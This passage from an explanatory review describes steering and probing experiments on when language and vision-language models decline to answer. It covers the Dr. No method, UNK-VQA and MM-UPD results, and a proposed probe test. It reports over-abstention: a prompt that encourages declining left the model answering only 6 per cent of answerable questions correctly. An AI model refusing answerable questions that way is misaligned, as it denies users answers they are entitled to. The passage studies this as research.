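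Steering experiments support this. Random vectors had no effect, while steering with the direction for missing knowledge also changed how often the model declined ambiguous and harmful requests. In one case, the researchers asked who plays a made-up character in a real film, and the model wrote that it didn't recall such a character. When they subtracted the direction for harm, it named an actress who was also made up. Attempts to make a model decline fewer requests on safety grounds could therefore also make it more likely to invent facts.

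These results come from two text-only models of 3 and 4 billion parameters. The cases of missing knowledge were questions containing an invented name, which is a clue that a photograph wouldn't give.

### The correct answers lost to steering

*Dr. No* tries to improve a vision-language model, LLaVA 1.6 7B, by steering it. The method uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the model's activations as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. The researchers found the features most active when the model correctly declined and those most active when it correctly answered. They then strengthened three of the first kind and weakened three of the second while the model read the prompt. To protect answerable questions, they made the effect stronger when features linked to declining were already active.

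The main test was UNK-VQA, a set of answerable and unanswerable questions about images, used here with "Unanswerable" among the answer options. The table compares the method with simpler ones. Its last column divides the gain on unanswerable questions by the loss on answerable ones.

| Method | Answerable, right (%) | Unanswerable, declined (%) | Points gained per point lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 37.5 | 33.2 | – |
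| Prompt that encourages declining | 6.1 | 93.8 | 1.9 |
| Fixed bonus for the "Unanswerable" option | 31.2 | 43.3 | 1.6 |
| Model checks its own answer | 30.4 | 48.5 | 2.2 |
| Ordinary steering | 33.1 | 45.2 | 2.7 |
| *Dr. No* | 31.5 | 50.3 | 2.9 |

Steering increased correct abstentions by about half, but the model lost 6 of its 37.5 points on answerable questions, or about one correct answer in six. Steering did better than a fixed bonus for declining, so it was at least somewhat selective about which questions the model declined. The sparse features added little, since ordinary steering balanced abstentions against correct answers nearly as well. The prompt made the model nearly useless to a user who wanted answers, because it then answered only 6 per cent of the answerable questions correctly.

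The method worked less well on the part of MM-UPD in which the picture and question make sense but the right answer is missing from the options. The model both answered the normal version and declined the altered one in 24.6 per cent of pairs without steering and 30.2 per cent with it. This share was 37.7 per cent with the prompt and 41.3 per cent with a rule of declining whenever the answer's probability was low. The researchers conclude that no single internal signal governs declining, which agrees with the finding of separate directions in text-only models.

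### What a researcher could test with the coffee pot

Suppose a model shown the jebena replies "a dallah". Vo and colleagues' method can't fully explain this error, because naming the pot in the question would give away the answer. A researcher could instead describe the pot in words, without the picture, and ask what Ethiopians call it. If the model then says "jebena", it has the word but didn't retrieve it from the photograph. If it fails in both English and Amharic, with and without the picture, it probably lacks the knowledge. Vo and colleagues' method works unchanged for a question such as where the pot comes from.

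None of this shows whether the model had any internal sign that "dallah" was a guess. To find out, researchers could train a probe on clear photographs of dishes, garments and tools, some of which the model can name and some of which it can't. The probe would have to work on countries and kinds of object that weren't in its training data, and beat a classifier given only the question and the country. Otherwise it might only be detecting that questions about Ethiopia are hard. Probes for correct answers to questions about species and landmarks make a positive result plausible, but none of the studies here ran this test on cultural questions.

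The directions for harm and missing knowledge in a model's activations are partly separate. This suggests that a probe could help show why a model declines to answer, for example by distinguishing a refusal to name a person in a portrait from a failure to recognise them. So far the evidence comes from text and from two small models.

All of this evidence is limited by model size, because researchers need a model's weights to read its activations. The probes and steering experiments on images used models with 2 to 12 billion parameters. The text-only circuit study extended its classifier to models with 27 and 35 billion parameters, where it again improved decisions. Only the developers of the leading commercial models can check directly whether those models carry similar signals.
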